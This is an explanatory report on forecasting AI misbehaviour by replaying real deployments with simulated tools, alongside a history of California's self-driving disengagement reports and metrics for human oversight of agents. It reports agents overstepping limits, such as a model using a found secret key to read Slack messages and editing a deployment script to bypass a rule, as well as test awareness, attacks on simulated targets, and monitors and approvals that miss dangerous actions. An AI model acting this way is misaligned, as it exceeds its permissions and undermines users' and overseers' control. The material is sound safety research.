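Discovering an unknown kind of fault takes more cases than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. Allowing for chance, this gave a detection threshold of roughly 1 in 35,000. The audit found nothing new, but concluding that there was no new misbehaviour above that rate depends on the assumption. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a single retrospective test on simulated conversations, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before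 the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, though calculator hacking was relatively common in that model.

A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias this introduces. Finding rare faults would then take fewer simulated conversations, but the method would not help find a danger that arises only because the new model has a tool that no earlier model had.

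### Simulating an agent's tools

Williams and colleagues often have no practical way to rebuild every file, database and online service as it was when the original agent used it. But if they run the candidate model on the live systems, it may leak sensitive information or make damaging changes, the same harms the test is meant to predict.

Their answer is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. To try this, they took about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5, then the candidate, redid the final turn of each trajectory, which could include many tool calls, and another copy of GPT-5.4 produced the results of those calls. The simulator had four aids:

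- The original trajectory. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt that result. The recording also preserves lost connections and other failures, which often provoke misbehaviour.
- The code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run commands on a copy of the project in an isolated container, provided they do not need the network or other outside systems.
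- A database of earlier calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a given tool usually returns.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a real request would probably have returned.

The researchers then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of the same turn and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

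This is a large improvement, but it shows only that the simulation is plausible, not that it is accurate. A simulator could report that a refund had gone through when the real payment system would have refused it, and the judge would have no basis for flagging the error. The judge and the simulator were also the same model, so they may share blind spots. A better check is whether simulated agents misbehave as often as real ones. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 doing its own work, the rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

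The sample was also favourable, because it included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code and so probably contains few jobs that depended mainly on outside systems. The original trajectory is the most direct guide to what the tools would have returned, but it is less useful once the new agent takes a substantially different path, which is likely to happen more often in longer tasks. Even read-only access carries some risk, because a request to an outside website can contain confidential data.

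### What agent replay has found

OpenAI has since used the method before releases, when a developer can still act on the findings. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report published with that model, reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 on replayed coding tasks, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change in the code, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

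OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger difference. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%.

In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why people were receiving duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it, without asking for permission, to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. In another, a rule allowed only the main version of the code to go live, and Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. Someone reviewing only chat replies would not have seen either act. A trial on live systems would also have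 revealed them, but the messages and the deployment would have been real.

The counts depend on the monitor. OpenAI had tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions and checking whether it still detected examples of that category. According to OpenAI, the monitor rated 95% of the serious examples as at least moderate, but fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, human reviewers looked mainly at cases rated serious, so they could miss an unfamiliar kind of failure that occurred in the replay.

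OpenAI also used replay to test safeguards after pausing its internal trial of a long-running model, but it cautioned that a replayed agent does not always repeat its original misbehaviour.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the forecast will be too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether a given conversation was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and, separately, for any thoughts about how somebody might grade or oversee it.

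| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
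| AIME (school mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The conventional tests are easy to spot, often from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file named solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork. The first column shows what a model can detect when asked, but a model working on a task may not check whether it is being tested.

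Oddly, the simulated conversations looked slightly less like tests than the real ones. One possible explanation, from a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and without a tool simulator these events are less common in replay than in real use. If so, the figure is low partly because the simulation has unrealistically few of them.

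The results for newer agents are less reassuring. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. The judge picked Astra's simulated trajectories as real 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier experiment, although that experiment used an older model as judge.

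The original work came from a mixture of models, so some of the difference may come from Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI also reports nearly identical rates of reasoning about grading or monitoring in real and simulated work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion expressed in the written reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better record, but this result cannot rule out unwritten suspicion.

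Models more often recognize that they are being tested when testers invent the scenario. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in which other language models simulated every tool. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the intended limits and attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs, compared with two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

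Astra often considered that its environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the environment. If it attacked only because it had recognized the targets as simulated, the results are weak evidence of what it would do in real work. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that tends to treat its environment as a test can therefore be dangerous in real use, because it may mistake a live system for a simulated one.

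### Replay by outsiders

All the forecasts so far come from OpenAI, which built the models and the tests and holds the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could make similar forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. Both also worked on OpenAI's main study, so they could check the forecasts from public data against private data.

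In the main study, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's figures. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, but this seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. For faults in the model's conduct, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

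Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out dangerous behaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This may be because both methods mainly pick up common faults, such as made-up facts, and reveal little about rare and serious ones. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

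Public replay works much less well for agents. On the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times larger than on the rest. WildChat conversations are short (about two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages) and date from a time when chatbots had few tools. To replay an agent's work, an outsider would also need the files and tool results from the original task, which often contain a company's private code or its customers' data.

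## Disengagement reports in California

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The state published these reports every year, whereas developers usually keep their shadow-mode logs and replayed conversations private. Journalists and researchers used the reports to compare systems that nobody outside the companies could test.

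### What companies had to report

The rule, which was section 227.50 of the state's regulations for most of the time it was in force, applied to every company with a testing permit. It covered only some disengagements and excluded routine ones, such as a test driver taking over to park for lunch. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, a disengagement was reportable if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For a car without a driver, a disengagement was reportable if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

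Each annual report covered the twelve months to 30 November. It listed each car's autonomous miles by month and, for each disengagement, the road type, whether the system or a person started it, and a short description of the cause.

Companies did not have to report disengagements that happened under a deployment permit, which lets them offer a service to the public. As the industry grew, the reports left out more driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than all companies' combined test miles in a typical year. The rule also excluded driver-assistance systems, so Tesla could report no disengagements for 2017 while its customers used Autopilot every day.

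### Twelve years of figures

These figures come from the companies' filings with the DMV. The last column is the miles divided by the disengagements.

| Company | Reporting year | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (later Waymo) | Sept 2014 to Nov 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1,271,587 | 114 | 11,154 |
| Waymo | 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
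| Waymo | 2021 | 2,325,843 | 292 | 7,965 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Cruise | 2021 | 876,105 | 21 | 41,719 |
| Uber | 2018 | 26,899 | 70,165 | 0.4 |
| Apple | 2018 | 79,745 | 69,510 | 1.1 |
| Apple | 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |

Uber's reported disengagement rate in 2018 was about 29,000 times Waymo's. Uber's cars were certainly worse, but the gap was that large mostly because the two companies were counting different things. Apple's rate improved about a hundredfold in a year, but in mid-2018 the company had begun to count only what it called important disengagements.

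In the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California, and 4.19 million of them were driverless. A driverless car has no one in it ready to take over, so for nearly half of the mileage the reports could no longer count driver takeovers, which they were mainly designed to do.

### What would have happened without the takeover

A takeover shows that a driver was worried, but not whether the driver was right to be. Google dealt with this by replaying takeovers in a simulator, and Waymo still does. The method has four steps:

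1. Engineers place the simulated car where the real one was at the moment of the takeover, at the same speed.
2. They let the driving software continue from there, using the recorded scene.
3. They model how other road users would have responded to the software's driving.
4. They check whether the simulated car hits anything and, if so, how severe the impact would be.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a stopped van, when the test driver brakes. In the simulation, the software brakes half a second after the driver did and slows the car by 4 metres per second every second. The car covers 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, so it stops 2.5 metres short of the van, and the engineers record a needless takeover. If the software brakes a full second after the driver did, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop and hits the van at about 4.5 metres per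 second, so the engineers record a prevented crash.

In its first report to the DMV, Google said that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and that it used its simulator to help decide which driver takeovers were relevant to safety. It reported 341 disengagements. In 272, the system had detected a fault and handed over control, and in the other 69, the driver had taken over for safety. Google's simulations indicated that without the takeover, the car would have made contact with something in 13 of those 69 cases, including two in which the object was a traffic cone.

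These 13 simulated contacts were probably the most useful data in the report. But they depended on Google's software, judgement and model of how other people drive, and the state did not require companies to provide such an analysis. A company whose simulator predicted too few contacts could classify more takeovers as unnecessary and leave them out of its report.

### Does a lower rate mean a safer car?

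Anyone who reads "fewer disengagements per mile" as "safer" is relying on five assumptions:

1. Test drivers take over when the software is about to cause harm, and seldom at other times.
2. Companies report the same kinds of takeover.
3. They test on equally difficult roads.
4. Publishing the rate does not change how anyone behaves.
5. A system that needs fewer takeovers will crash less often when nobody is there to take over.

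According to Google's own simulations, only 13 of its 341 disengagements would have led to contact if the driver had not taken over. If engineers had eliminated the other 328, the distance per disengagement would have risen from 1,244 miles to 32,641, and the car would have been just as likely to hit something without its driver. Some of those 328 revealed real faults, but the disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety because it can improve 26-fold without preventing a collision.

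Drivers can also miss dangerous errors. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk examined this problem in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They point out that the safety of a road test depends on two things multiplied together:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of those errors that the driver fails to correct

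Drivers tend to miss a larger share of the software's errors as those errors become rarer, because people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The car will crash about once in a million miles. If a better version makes one such error every 10,000 miles, but a bored driver misses one in 50, the car will crash about once in 500,000 miles. The disengagement rate would improve tenfold, but crashes would become twice as common. The test driver who was looking at a phone in Tempe shows that this danger is realistic.

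Companies differed as much in how they reported disengagements as in how their cars drove. Under the rule, each company decided when "safe operation" had required a takeover, and the filings from Uber and Apple show how far those decisions could differ. A company that reported every doubtful case looked worse than one that left them out.

Disengagement rates also depend on the roads where a company tests. Waymo's distance per disengagement fell by 73% between 2020 and 2021, as it expanded its testing in San Francisco. Harder streets are a much more likely cause than software that became nearly four times worse in a year. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, complained in 2020 that companies could improve their figures by driving on easy suburban roads and highways, and said it was a myth that disengagements show readiness for commercial service. Waymo said publicly the same year that the measure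 gave little insight into its system's abilities. Both companies had an interest in this argument, but their figures were among the best in the state, so they were not just excusing a poor result.

Koopman's strongest objection is that publishing disengagement rates rewards companies whose test drivers wait to see whether the software will recover, even though drivers keep the public safe by taking over at the first sign of trouble. Google wrote in its first report that it was not trying to minimise disengagements. That was the right policy for safety, but it would hurt a company's position in a ranking by disengagement rate.

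Even if disengagement rates were reported honestly and measured on the same roads by the same rules, extrapolating their trend would not be a suitable basis for safety claims. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, explains why. Engineers fix the common causes of takeovers first, so the trend mostly reflects those causes. The rare errors that kill people may be unchanged, and a new software version can introduce others.

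### One system, two rates

Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. In every 10,000 miles on city streets, the software makes two dangerous errors and has 20 doubtful moments that would end harmlessly without a takeover. On freeways, it makes 0.5 dangerous errors and has five doubtful moments over the same distance. Company A drives mostly in the city and reports a takeover for every dangerous error and doubtful moment. Company B drives mostly on freeways and reports only the takeovers that its simulator classifies as prevented crashes. This example assumes the simulator is always right.

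| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Dangerous errors | 17 | 8 |
| Doubtful moments | 170 | 80 |
| Disengagements reported | 187 | 8 |
| Miles per disengagement | 535 | 12,500 |

Company B looks 23 times better than Company A, though both use the same software. If Company B had used Company A's reporting threshold, it would have reported 88 disengagements, or one every 1,136 miles. Its easier roads therefore account for a factor of about two, and the reporting threshold for a factor of 11.

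Suppose Company B tells its drivers to intervene less, and one of them fails to prevent a crash. Unless the company reports the switch to manual driving after the impact, its disengagements fall from eight to seven and its rate improves to 14,286 miles per disengagement.

### What the reports were good for

The reports were still useful as a rare public source on how far each company had tested, on what kinds of road, and with what sorts of failure. A reader who ignored the company rankings could still learn that a company had hardly driven that year, or that its cars kept failing for the same reason. A trend within one company was also informative as long as its roads, drivers and reporting rules stayed the same.

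Researchers outside the industry could use the data without a company's permission. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), for example, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 as a first step toward identifying the limitations of automated vehicles.

San Francisco, where much of the driving took place, wanted to keep the measure. The county's transportation authority asked the DMV to require enough data to calculate rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles (SFCTA, 2025). The disengagement rate would then be one warning sign among several, and if a company suppressed takeovers, this might be detectable from its crash figures.

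### Why the state dropped them

The DMV at first planned to expand the reports. Its draft rules of August 2024 would have required companies to report disengagements monthly instead of annually. San Francisco's municipal transportation agency welcomed the change (SFMTA, 2024), but the industry objected. In December 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the reports with a narrower measure, and the final rules of 28 April 2026 did so.

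The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is present, and that the department no longer considers them the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted companies' argument that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the measures under discussion.

The criticism of the data is sound, but the DMV overstates what the old rule required. It says the rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the definition quoted to legislators covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies that reported routine switches were therefore reporting more than they had to. The DMV could have enforced a common threshold, which would have improved comparisons between companies but would not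 have removed the incentive to take over late.

### A bad decision without a malfunction

Companies that test with a driver now have to report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. The definition has three parts:

- There is a malfunction in the automated driving system, in another vehicle system, or in both.
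- Because of the malfunction, the automated driving system can no longer be relied on to do its share of the driving "on a sustained basis".
- Such failures include, but are not limited to, situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

The definition clearly covers a dead sensor or a crashed computer, but it is much less clear whether it covers software that works exactly as built and makes a terrible decision. Suppose a car's cameras and computers are all working, but the software predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb when she is about to step out, and the test driver brakes. Under the old rule this was a disengagement, because safety required the driver to take immediate control. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a wrong prediction is a malfunction.

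The wording suggests that a single misjudgement often doesn't count. It does not obviously stop the system from driving "on a sustained basis", since the system may drive well for the next hour. The DMV also states that a takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation. When the trucking company Kodiak complained that the term was vague and might recreate disengagement reporting, the DMV replied that the new measure focuses on "objective, safety-critical events rather than subjective driver actions".

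Other DMV replies, however, favour broader reporting. Nuro, another developer, wanted to report only unexpected failures. The DMV refused because this might leave out dangerous events that arise from "foreseeable but still hazardous conditions". It also refused Waymo's request to limit the reports to failures likely to end a trip immediately without intervention. The DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists nine causes, including software issues, construction and the actions of other road users. Construction or a badly parked lorry would not make a car's computer malfunction, so including the last two causes makes more sense if the DMV expects companies to report some situations that the software handled badly.

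The replies to Kodiak, Nuro, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not settle the question. The narrow reading fits the words better, and a company that adopts it will have fewer failures to report. But that reading would leave out many of the errors that matter most in a system built on neural networks, which can produce wrong outputs with high confidence even when no component has failed. The DMV evidently knows the difference. A company applying for a driverless permit must describe its safety case, a structured argument in which the DMV asks separately about functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, and the safety of the intended function, which concerns dangers from systems that work as designed.

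SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it called the new term, which was meant to end arguments about what counts, "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one.

### Stops, hard braking and miles

Companies file three other reports alongside the new measure, monthly for cars in testing and quarterly for deployed cars. The quarterly reports fill the earlier gap in reporting on commercial services, although companies have to report hard braking only for cars in testing.

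| Report | What a company has to report | Which cars it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A human takes over because of a failure | Cars with a test driver, and deployed cars that need a human ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | A car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely | Driverless cars |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars |
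| Miles | Total distance driven on public roads | Test cars and deployed cars |

Companies now have to report how long each immobilisation lasted and whether the car obstructed emergency services, stopped on rail tracks or became stuck at the same time as others in its fleet. This is an improvement, because a driverless car that can't handle a situation usually stops, and the old reports included little about how long it blocked the road.

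The definition of an immobilised car may still miss many stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But the cars eventually completed their trips, and a car that sets off again by itself may not count as immobilised. Only days earlier, the SFMTA had warned that a car could wait 30 minutes for remote advice without the company considering it unable to continue.

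Hard braking is a warning sign that does not depend on a test driver's judgement. It matters because other drivers often run into the back of automated cars. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But hard braking is good driving if the car is stopping for a child who runs into the road rather than for a plastic bag. Companies have to report what kind of object triggered the braking, but the DMV dropped its plan to make them describe all the contributing factors.

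Excluding roads with speed limits below 35 mph leaves a larger gap in the reports. The DMV excluded them because it considers unexpected braking more dangerous at higher speeds. SFMTA objected that, apart from freeways, San Francisco has virtually no streets with a limit of 35 mph or more. Most of the city's hard braking will therefore go unreported, including braking for pedestrians and cyclists, whom a car can kill at lower speeds.

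The public may also see less of the new data than of the old. A group representing California cities asked for public access to the reports, but the California DMV declined, saying that raw reports could reveal trade secrets, personal data or sensitive safety information. The regulator will have more frequent and more varied data than before, but the independent researchers who showed how misleading the disengagement rate could be may have less.

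### Federal crash reports

Companies have less room to decide what counts as a crash than what counts as a takeover. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, last revised in June 2025. They must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days. They must report less serious ones monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

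The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a last-moment switch to manual control, whether by the driver or the system, does not exempt the company from reporting. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. NHTSA traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding error in the software.

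California now requires companies to send it the same reports on crashes in the state that they must file under a federal order, whether the cars are in testing or deployed. If the federal government rescinds the order, the June 2025 version will continue to apply in California.

In the year before June 2026, companies reported 927 crashes nationwide, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. They also can't be converted into crash rates, because the data collected under the federal order do not include miles driven. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven four times as far, and so have a lower crash rate.

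Kodiak wanted California to rely mainly on crash reports. The DMV refused because crash reports reveal a problem only after a crash, and omit near misses and failing equipment that might have given a warning. Disengagement reports were supposed to provide that warning, and the state now hopes to get it from data on system failures, stops and hard braking.

The new mileage reports will let the DMV calculate each company's crash rate in California. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency had asked the DMV to require separate mileage figures for each county and large city, because a mile on an empty highway is not comparable to a mile downtown. The final rules do not require this, so a company can still lower its statewide crash rate by adding easy miles, as it could with its disengagement rate.

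## Counting human interventions and incidents in AI agents' work

California's disengagement reports failed as a way to rank self-driving car companies, partly because the companies counted different things, even though a takeover in a car always means that a person takes control from the software. An AI agent's work has no single equivalent. A person can refuse an action, stop the agent halfway through a task or undo its work the next day, and a monitoring program or the agent itself can also halt a task.

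### What could count as a disengagement

Several of these events are usually counted per turn. A turn is everything the agent does from a user's message until it finishes, it asks something or the user stops it.

| Event | Definition | What a count of it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refused approval | A person rejects an action that the agent has asked to take | Harmful actions that the person approves, and actions the agent may take without asking |
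| Interruption | A person stops the agent while it is working | Harm that happens before anyone notices |
| Correction | A person rejects the result of a finished turn or asks for changes | Errors that nobody finds |
| Rollback | Someone restores the state before the agent's action | Actions that nobody can undo, often the worst ones |
| Automatic stop | A monitoring program blocks an action | Dangers that the program does not recognise |
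| Agent's question | The agent pauses to ask for information or a decision | Mistakes the agent makes confidently |

Automatic stops and questions from the agent are not human interventions. They resemble disengagements that a self-driving car's own system initiated, which California counted together with those the driver initiated.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses a definition closer to the one used in driving, where an intervention is an unbroken stretch in which the human takes the steps instead of the agent. Its frequency is the number of such stretches relative to all actions, and its intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. Someone who takes over once and makes 40 clicks would have a low frequency but a high intensity. Refusing to approve an agent's action would probably not count as an intervention, because the person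 takes no step in the agent's place.

Some of the most effective supervision leaves no event to count. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the work. A developer who never gives the agent the password to the live database, for example, will not have to interrupt its work on that database. Lapses in supervision are just as hard to see. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe supervising an AI less closely, but they often had not noticed it at the time.

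### Anthropic's figures

The best-known data come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. It used a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, which Anthropic could examine only one at a time, and data from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

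| Measure | Starting point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that users interrupt | 5%, for users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, in August 2025 | 3.3, in December 2025 |

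Experienced users thus approve more and interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the study could not separate the two effects.

The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session looks more like evidence of a better agent, because Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. But the staff were also learning to use it, and the amount of work in a session varies.

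Anthropic also sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

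At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows combined) may not have involved any mistake by the agent. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons for interrupting. Even so, Anthropic judged 0.8% of customers' tool calls to be irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in its sample.

The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026 and mix real work with tests. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of calls, but regards this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

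### One agent, two intervention rates

Suppose a company gives the same agent to two departments. In the first, new users account for 80% of turns and experienced users for 20%. In the second, the proportions are reversed. With Anthropic's interruption rates, the departments would report

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 9% = 5.8%

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 9% = 8.2%

The second department's agent seems to need 41% more interruptions, although the software is identical.

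Newer data also show large differences between users. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but an agent's intervention rate evidently depends heavily on who supervises it.

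In Anthropic's sample, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. An agent that does harder work may therefore have fewer actions refused simply because people are involved in a smaller share of its tool calls.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Anthropic's figures from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 programming sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to log their work publicly. Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine-tenths of these interventions.

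The two studies disagree about whether the agent asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Their volunteers were early adopters, and the two teams used different classifiers and looked at different months, so it is unclear which result is more typical. A ranking based on such counts would be unreliable if two teams studying the same product cannot agree on which event is more common.

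Baumann and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that intervention rates are a poor guide to harm. They ran a security scanner on the code that developers kept. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of that code, the scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate in sessions where people and agents wrote the code together. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session.

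### Approvals that nobody reads

Counts of refused approvals are less reliable than they seem, even though the agent asks and the person's answer is on record. According to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are willing to refuse, but they give much less attention to a request to run one more command.

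To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both checks together would still have let 110 through.

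These results make the refusal rate almost useless as a measure of danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of all requests. Only about one refusal in 220 would then concern a dangerous command. If the agent made twice as many dangerous requests, the refusal rate would rise only to about 3.01%.

Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect them to be much more careful. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This was more common among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), perhaps because heavy users hear about more problems.

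When a customer switches to the classifier, now the default on most plans, automatic blocks replace almost all refused approvals, even though the agent hasn't changed. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Someone would have to judge the blocked actions to tell whether that rate reflects a reckless agent or an overcautious classifier.

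Anthropic took a better approach when it compared the two kinds of supervision by counting harm directly, whether or not anyone had intervened. A model scored the harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, a 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. A second score recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison does not prove that the classifier caused the difference, because users had chosen their own mode and the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

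### Tool calls, turns, tasks or hours

A count of harmful events also needs a measure of exposure. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 similar jobs for the online shop that charged customers twice for delivery. Agent A often asks for instructions and makes few tool calls, while Agent B works alone for long stretches and reads many files before it acts. Reviewers then count every change the shop had not authorised.

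| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Tool calls | 60,000 | 160,000 |
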